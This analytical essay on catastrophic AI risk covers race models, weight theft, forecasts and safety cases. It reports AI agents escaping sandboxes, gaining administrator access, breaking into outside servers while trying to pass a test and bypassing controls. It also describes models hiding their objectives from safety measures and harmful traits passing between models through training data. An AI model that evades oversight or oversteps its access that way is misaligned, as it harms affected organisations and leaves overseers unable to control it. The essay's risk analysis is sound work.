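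A small improvement at each step could matter if an attack required many steps. Suppose a project has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, so the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 60%, it would succeed almost 8% of the time. This calculation assumes that AI helps with every step, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection, and a chatbot's advice may do little to provide them.

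There is some evidence that people try to misuse AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The safeguards therefore catch some misuse, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they miss.

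### Theft of the weights

A developer can suspend a dangerous model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Anthropic's share prospectus lists hostile governments and the company's own staff as possible thieves. Spies could get jobs there under false identities or pressure existing employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

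The size of the weights offers some protection because copying them takes time. If they fill one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that store them to 10 megabits a second, a hacker needs about nine days to copy them. At 10 gigabits a second, it takes less than 15 minutes. But the delay helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic. In July OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had regained access to the internet.

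The July incident also suggests that AI agents could become a new kind of insider, since a spy might be able to trick an agent already working inside a company instead of getting hired there. In that incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company has since tightened access to its weights.

A stolen model harms the public only if the thief has enough computing power to run it and puts it to harmful use. A government that stole a model to improve its own chatbots would damage the developer's business, while a criminal group might use one for the attacks described above. A stolen model also gives the thief less of an advantage as freely available models catch up, and OpenAI expects those models to soon match the hacking abilities its agents showed in July. Theft would therefore be most dangerous in the first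 months after a developer trains a model with a new harmful ability.

### Flaws passed on to the next model

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that its engineers deliver about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Some of that code helps to train and test later models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model could pass its own errors on to its successors, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

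A bug in a training program is the simplest way one developer's faulty system could harm people who never used it. Models also produce training examples for other models and grade their answers, so a model that slightly favours bad answers could train its successor to produce them.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a model to prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers also transferred harmful tendencies this way, even after filtering the data. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same starting model, but that is common within a single developer.

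After the July incident, OpenAI found a related problem in a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the finished model more likely to do similar things in the hacking test. The example shows how training can strengthen unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't show that one released model passed that behaviour to the next.

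Whether a flaw lasts depends on who checks for it. If reviewers miss a particular flaw 10% of the time in each generation, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving three generations. If the developer instead relies on a model that shares the flaw and misses it 90% of the time, the chance is 73%. Human reviewers and models from other developers are useful because they are less likely to miss the same flaws. But there may not be enough time for their checks if new models arrive as quickly as Anthropic's filing suggests they could.

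### How far is this from a catastrophe?

California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. No one has reported any deaths from the Hugging Face attack, and neither company has published its cost. If investigating and rebuilding each of the 41 servers had cost $1 million, which is probably much too high, the total would have been $41 million, about 4% of the law's threshold for property damage.

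Cyberattacks can do far more damage than that, even without AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers spread malware called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware wiped computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test, the hackers intended to destroy data.

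The table sets out what would still have to happen for each mechanism to cause mass death or very large damage.

| Mechanism | What has happened so far | What a catastrophe would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flaw shared by many users | Short outages and some weeks of poorer answers | A serious error in essential services that appears almost everywhere before anyone notices, and backups that fail |
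| Agents acting without permission | Break-ins at several organisations, with limited known damage | Access to something like a power grid or hospital network, destructive actions, and a slow response |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Faster attacks on known flaws | An attacker who wants widespread destruction, a weakness in widely used systems, and slow recovery |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Attempts that Anthropic says it blocked | Skilled people, materials, successful production and release, and a public-health response that fails |
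| Theft of the weights | No confirmed public case as of December 2025 | A thief with enough computing power, and then the steps needed for misuse |
| Flaws passed on to successors | Laboratory evidence, and bad habits reinforced during training | A dangerous flaw that survives repeated checks and then causes harm through one of the other routes |

California's complaint lists power grids, hospitals and financial institutions as possible targets of future attacks. The July incident supports part of that concern, because it showed that agents could get past the defences of two technology companies without a person directing them. It is much weaker evidence that agents would try to disable a hospital, because disabling one would not have helped them pass their test.

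People who have studied the incident disagree about how worrying it is. According to Mills, some at OpenAI regard it as a one-off that better controls will keep from happening again. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Several of the conditions are easy to change, as the optimists say, but the incident on 20 September, if California describes it accurately, shows that an agent could still escape after OpenAI had changed some of them.

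An agent could also cause serious damage without trying to. On 4 July, a few days before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents sent so many requests to one of the company's internal services that it stopped working. That service supplied software packages to the agents' sandboxes, so the company could take it offline and rebuild it over a few days. A hospital could not wait that long if its patient records system were overloaded in the same way.

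## Does the catastrophic argument depend on one developer or on all of them?

If OpenAI ran out of money, its rivals would limit the economic damage, because customers could switch to Anthropic or Google and those companies might rent the empty data centres. But the same rivals add to the risk of an AI catastrophe, because each of them trains models that could cause one, and good safeguards at Google don't make a dangerous model at OpenAI safe.

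### Adding up the chances

Suppose each of N developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these risks are independent, meaning a catastrophe at one developer doesn't change the probability of one at another. The chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one is 1−(1−p)^N. The table uses a risk of 1% per developer as an illustration, not an estimate.

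| Case | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Five developers at 1% each | 4.9% |
| One leaves and the other four stay at 1% | 3.9% |
| One leaves and the other four hurry, reaching 1.3% each | 5.1% |

One developer's departure makes the world safer only if the risk at each of the other four, initially 1%, stays below 1.25%.

It also matters which developer leaves. If one careless developer has a risk of 3% and four careful ones have 0.5% each, the total is again 4.9%. It falls to 2.0% if the careless one goes bankrupt, but only to 4.4% if a careful one does. Bankruptcy removes the company that runs out of money, which may not be the careless one.

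The risks are not really independent, because developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, and they hire each other's staff. In the extreme case, a flaw in the shared method would appear at all five developers or at none, so the total risk would be 1% and losing one developer would not change it. A near-disaster at one company could also frighten the others into taking more care. A rival's model might also help contain a dangerous one, much as Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the July break-in.

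### Would the remaining developers hurry?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

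When nobody knows how skilled any team is, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 80% with five. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so cutting corners is less likely to hurt the team that does it, but it improves that team's chance of winning by as much as before.

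However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only unskilled teams cut corners, and an unskilled team rarely beats many rivals. With μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams matter only through their effect on the race. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, which doesn't fit that assumption.

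Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models every developer as adding to the risk. Each one gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

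In both baselines, the survivors would slow down after a rival failed, which is the opposite of the table's last row. But Gan keeps each developer's computing power fixed. A real bankruptcy would release data centres and researchers, and the survivors could speed up by acquiring them even if they were no keener to race. I would not assume either effect is larger.

Whether developers have to race depends on what they stand to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. The comparison holds only if the risk to the developer itself is low enough. In one version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers that both work safely earn 59 points each.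 A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 points if it escapes disaster and nothing if it doesn't. Against a safe rival, cutting corners is therefore the better choice when the chance of disaster is 30%, because it averages about 85 points, but the worse choice when the chance is 60%, because it averages about 49.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a company that gets ahead of it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

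The cooperative result holds only if the companies recognise the danger and a disaster would ruin them. A catastrophe that killed other people but left the developers in business would give them much less reason to slow down.

The two race models also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's abilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. The models probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other. The second assumption is closer to how AI companies behave.

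### One optimist is enough

Developers could release something harmful even if none of them cared about winning. Suppose five developers can each build a system that would do more harm than good, and each honestly estimates its value. The most optimistic one effectively decides for everybody, because one release is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

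The formula is again 1−(1−p)^N, where p is now the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful project for a good one. In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a single developer misjudges it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

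They recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, demand a more favourable estimate before acting, or accept a group decision. If the five developers decided by majority vote, a harmful release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and its probability would drop from 58% to about 3%. American biologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference the following year had settled on guidelines.

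The curse also applies when any one developer can block a good project. If a useful pause needs all five developers to agree and each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access would probably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. The point is fair for science and journalism. But societies survived the mistakes of past mavericks as well as benefiting from their successes, so that record is weak evidence about irreversible mistakes.

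AI developers fit the model imperfectly. They see much of the same evidence, so their errors overlap and the curse is weaker than the formula implies. But they all have a financial interest in releasing, and a vote among them wouldn't remove that shared bias.

### Staying at the front to keep others out

Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly by arguing that less careful companies would otherwise lead the field. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that reading, the careful developer can stay in front only by doing the work that many safety researchers fear most.

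Suppose the careful developer has a 0.5% risk and its four rivals have 1.2% each, for a total of 5.2%. If the careful developer leaves and a company with a 1.2% risk replaces it, the total rises to 5.9%. If nobody replaces it, the total falls to 4.7%. Being more careful than its rivals is therefore not enough to justify staying.

The argument is stronger if the careful developer also makes its rivals safer. If they adopt its research and each rival's risk falls to 1%, the total is 4.4%, and staying is better than leaving even if nobody would have replaced it. If competition from it instead raises each rival's risk to 1.4%, the total is 6.0%, and staying is worse than leaving whether or not another developer would have replaced it. Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree largely about which effect is bigger, and nobody has measured either.

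Gan calculates what happens if one of three developers slows to the pace that a rule binding all three would set. Its rivals respond by cutting the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under the rule it would fall to 6%, so in this model one developer acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. If winning is worth less, though, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

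Every developer can believe this argument about itself, but they can't all be the most careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a version of this problem the "Saviour's Trap", in which developers that differ in how safe they are, or believe they are, have an extra reason to be first. Money encourages the same belief. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

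### Fewer developers and concentrated power

If every developer adds risk, the obvious way to reduce it is to have fewer developers. A single developer would have nobody to race, and its risk would have to be 4.9% to match the combined risk of five developers at 1% each.

It might well reach that figure, because no competitor would look for faults in its models or hire the employees who objected to its plans. The formula also leaves out the danger from whoever controls the company. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. A company that had this to itself could overpower its competitors and perhaps its government. Putting the government in charge would not remove the problem. The Decoder notes that Amodei, in an essay published in June 2026, describes the state as both a legitimate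 protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

A rule on speed could give most of the benefit without the monopoly. In Gan's calculations, three developers under a common rule are far safer than two that race. Someone would have to check that the companies complied, and competition authorities would want to know that they weren't also agreeing on prices. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

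In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked for something closer to a common rule. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", called on the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and that both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown.

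Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capabilities research immediately, because no one could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Immediate publication would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, because a dangerous finding would reach everyone who might be optimistic enough to use it.

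### One decisive system or many smaller harms

The formula treats a catastrophe as a single event that one developer causes. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have usually described it that way. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. In this account, one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, even if all the others are careful.

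Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" route with an "accumulative" one, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, unemployment and the loss of rights gradually weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived makes them collapse permanently. Her example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, already fragile markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts then grow into wars.

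In such a story, it makes little sense to ask which developer caused the harm. Suppose the products of five developers each do one unit of damage to institutions every year, and society can repair four units a year, so the damage builds up by one unit a year. If one developer goes bankrupt, the build-up stops if its customers give up AI, but continues at the same rate if they switch to its rivals. The total use of AI and society's capacity for repair matter much more here than the number of companies.

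This account could also supply some of the missing steps between a developer's bankruptcy and a catastrophe, since a financial crash is one shock that might hit weakened institutions. But the institutions would already have to be close to collapse, and in that state almost any other shock could have the same effect.

Critics object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, because most economies were growing again within a year or so. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test her hypothesis with simulations and data.

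The two accounts call for different precautions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends international control of the most advanced systems. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial supervisors do. Closing one reckless developer could prevent the paperclip disaster but would do little to change the 2040 scenario.

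### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the danger is as sudden as the decisive account implies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of new methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give people time to notice faults and keep control.

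They also oppose confining AI to a few trusted companies, because each would become a single point of failure. They would rather strengthen the defences of everyone a bad model might harm. If they are right, the probability p in the formula depends less on what a developer builds than on how banks, hospitals and armies use it.

The British survey of financial firms supports their view, since hardly any had given an agent broad autonomy. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to reconcile with it, because the intrusion came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Slow adoption by cautious organisations doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes during testing, or from criminals, who can use AI without the approvals a hospital would require.

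Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents did limited damage and that ordinary security measures could have stopped them. That seems right about the July incident, but their argument assumes that developers apply those measures, and OpenAI let the test continue after an alert.

A second reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies are the fastest adopters of their own models. Anthropic's engineers can use a new Claude model to build the next one without waiting for a slow-moving institution to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect other bottlenecks, such as slow real-world experiments, to limit how much this speeds up development.

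Events may settle part of the argument fairly soon. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a large group of agents, according to Boston 25 News. If models still can't do anything close to that by the autumn of 2027, the case for slower progress will be considerably stronger.

### An accident at one company, restrictions on all

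A catastrophe, or even a serious accident, could also cause the economic losses that people fear from a bankruptcy. Anthropic warns investors that a major incident involving "any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models had not caused it.

This has happened in the nuclear industry. After the accident at the Fukushima plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors closed one after another, until all of them were shut by May 2012. Most belonged to companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima. Japan had to import far more gas and coal to replace the electricity.

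If governments stopped the training of new models, all developers would need fewer data centres at the same time. OpenAI's bankruptcy alone would probably not cause a general retreat from AI that could bring on a recession, but an accident that led to a ban on training might.

Governments sometimes act against one company and leave the rest of its industry alone. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded that model and let Airbus aircraft keep flying. The response depends on whether people blame one product or the technology itself. So far, governments have treated AI more like the 737 MAX. After the Hugging Face intrusion, California sued only OpenAI, and the White House Accord is voluntary. An incident that killed people, or similar failures at several developers, would make a general ban more likely.

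### Would anyone switch off a model that the economy needs?

Economic dependence can also increase physical danger. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, and a record third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. Politicians also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A government that suspected a widely used model was dangerous would have to weigh that suspicion against falling pensions and disrupted hospitals, and it might wait for better evidence. Japan faced a similar choice in July 2012, when the public was still hostile to nuclear power. It restarted two reactors because the government feared electricity shortages.

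Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed its controls, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

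These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes give up money for safety. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) relays an argument that developers are unlikely to stop scaling up their models if they can't make a convincing case that the models are safe. The pauses don't refute that prediction, because they followed actual incidents and most were short, and it would be much harder to stop indefinitely for lack of such a case.

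OpenAI spends roughly $80 billion a year. If half of that went to training and the machines sat idle during a pause, a two-week pause would waste about $1.5 billion, which a company with more than $100 billion in cash can afford. A year-long pause would waste $40 billion, and OpenAI's rivals would have newer models to sell.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused mainly in response to their own incidents, rather than acting together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the others should pause related work too.

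The pauses are also a weak test of the worry about dependence, because almost nobody outside the companies depended on what they paused. No customer had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT throughout. The closest case is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, but customers had had access to it for only three days.

A real test would be withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year. A government could more easily order that model offline if hospitals could switch to a rival's. Competitors therefore add to the number of possible disasters but also make each one easier to stop. They would not help if the fault lay in a method that all the developers used, because the substitutes would have to go offline too.

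## How can estimates of such stakes be tested?

Nobody knows whether one developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10%, 1% or 0.01%, because no developer has ever caused one. Claims about what would follow a developer's bankruptcy are easier to test. No company like OpenAI has gone bankrupt either, but economists can break such a claim into steps, such as lost orders and falling share prices, and check each step against company accounts and earlier slumps.

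For example, Eisman believes that AI spending accounts for at least half of American growth. Benzinga's *Big Short Legend Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Failure Could Trigger 'Immediate Recession'* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 39% for the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 28% for similar spending at the peak of the dot-com boom. Eisman's estimate and the economists' 39% cover different periods, so both could be right, and anyone can redo the calculation from the national accounts.

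Recessions are also common enough that their past frequency provides a baseline. The United States has had twelve since 1948, or about one every six and a half years, so the chance of one starting in any given 16 months is a little under 20%. At the end of August 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a recession by the end of 2027 at about 30%. That was somewhat higher than the historical rate alone would suggest, but the traders had staked only about $267,000.

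People can still disagree about which past slump is the right comparison. *After the AI Crash* (2026) argues that opaque financing could make an AI bust look more like 2008 than the dot-com crash. American output fell by about 4% after 2007 but by only about 0.3% in the recession of 2001. TechStory reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks the failure of a major AI company might contribute to a mild recession at worst. Better data on who has lent to whom could narrow the disagreement.

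The historical record is nearly useless for testing estimates of catastrophic risk. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe had been 10% since then, the chance of four years without one would have been 66%, compared with almost 100% if the yearly risk had been 0.01%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger one. The record could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

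### Asking researchers and forecasters

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results only in September 2026.

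AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%. A few very high answers can pull the average above the median. For example, if nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the average is 14%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

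The median was 5% in 2023, but opinion probably changed less than the doubling to 10% suggests. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% already did so in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

The low response rate matters if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If only a quarter of those who ignored the invitation would have answered 10% or more, the true share would be about 28% instead of 51%. The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. The researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap.

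The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel's figures in the table below come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The table also includes *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). That study used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers.

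| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no deadline | Median 10%, average 18.3% |
| 272 AI experts in the Delphi study, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm within five years, if safety practices don't improve | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24 |
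| Experts on the forecasting panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in how the outcomes are defined. The forecasting panel's threshold, ten per cent of humanity, is more than 800 million people, so a disaster could easily fall far short of it and still count in the Delphi study.

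But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by late 2030. It is still hard to see how both groups could be right, even though the Delphi experts could count intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues reported averages instead of medians.

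The Delphi figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of belief, not as real-world frequencies.

People who work at the AI companies often give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These three estimates can't be averaged because their time frames differ and Williams's assumes no regulation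 or slowdown.

Anyone who predicts extinction should also explain what would kill the people who survive a collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even such a collapse would not by itself kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

### Who forecasts better?

Experts are about twice as worried as superforecasters about a catastrophe this century. The gap was wider in a 2022 tournament, when superforecasters put the chance of a similar disaster at about 2% and AI specialists put it at 12%. The two panels had different members, so it's unclear whether anyone changed their mind. "Expert" is also a loose term. The 277 experts who answered questions in August and September 2025 included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave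 2* (2025).

Both groups may be biased. People may choose to study AI safety because they already expect disaster. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions with many precedents, and may rely too much on the past when judging something new.

The 2022 tournament partly tests such estimates. *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI. This is a reason to take the specialists seriously, but it is only weak evidence of which group is right about 2100.

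Waiting until 2030 won't settle which estimate is more accurate either. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.000001 and one who said 0.3% scores 0.000009, both close to the perfect score of 0.

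The speed of AI progress is easier to check. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can by then match the best people at both mental and physical work. Observers will know by 2030 which scenario is closer to the truth, and the experts' answers indicate how much they should then revise their estimates.

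Some disagreements may last much longer. In an earlier project, the institute brought together worried specialists and sceptical forecasters to debate at length. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the most important questions that events could settle soon would probably narrow that gap by only one point.

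### Tests and safety cases

Developers can also test what a model is able to do, or how often it misbehaves. If it never misbehaves in 3,000 runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. With a million uses a day, a rate just under that would still produce almost 1,000 failures daily.

That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan). A good test result may therefore become weaker evidence as models improve.

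A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, not the regulator, has to make the argument, so a lack of evidence counts against the operator.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) described four arguments that an AI developer could use to argue that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or the developer could rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. If tests show that a coding agent can't break into a well-defended network, the first argument may be enough to justify releasing it. Once an agent can, the developer has to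 show that monitoring would catch an attack in time, which an inspector could check by staging one.

A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because its authors had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

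### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg built this possibility into the arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were thinking of physicists who had calculated that a new particle accelerator had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Such a calculation gives the risk if the argument is sound. The total risk also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed:

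total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is mistaken contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

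Refining the original calculation would barely reduce the total. If the developer reduced its figure from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million. If outside reviewers instead cut the chance of a serious mistake from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 2 in a million.

Scientists do make such mistakes. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

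The same formula can reduce an alarming estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but there is a 60% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 21%. The formula also applies to economic risks. An economist may think there is a 5% chance that OpenAI's bankruptcy would cause a recession. But if there is a 20% chance that she has missed an important link between lenders, and the chance of a recession would then be 50%, her estimate should be 14%.

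The weak point is estimating the risk if the argument is flawed, because that estimate can't come from the argument itself. The forecasts above are one possible source, although they are very uncertain.

### Where the law draws the line

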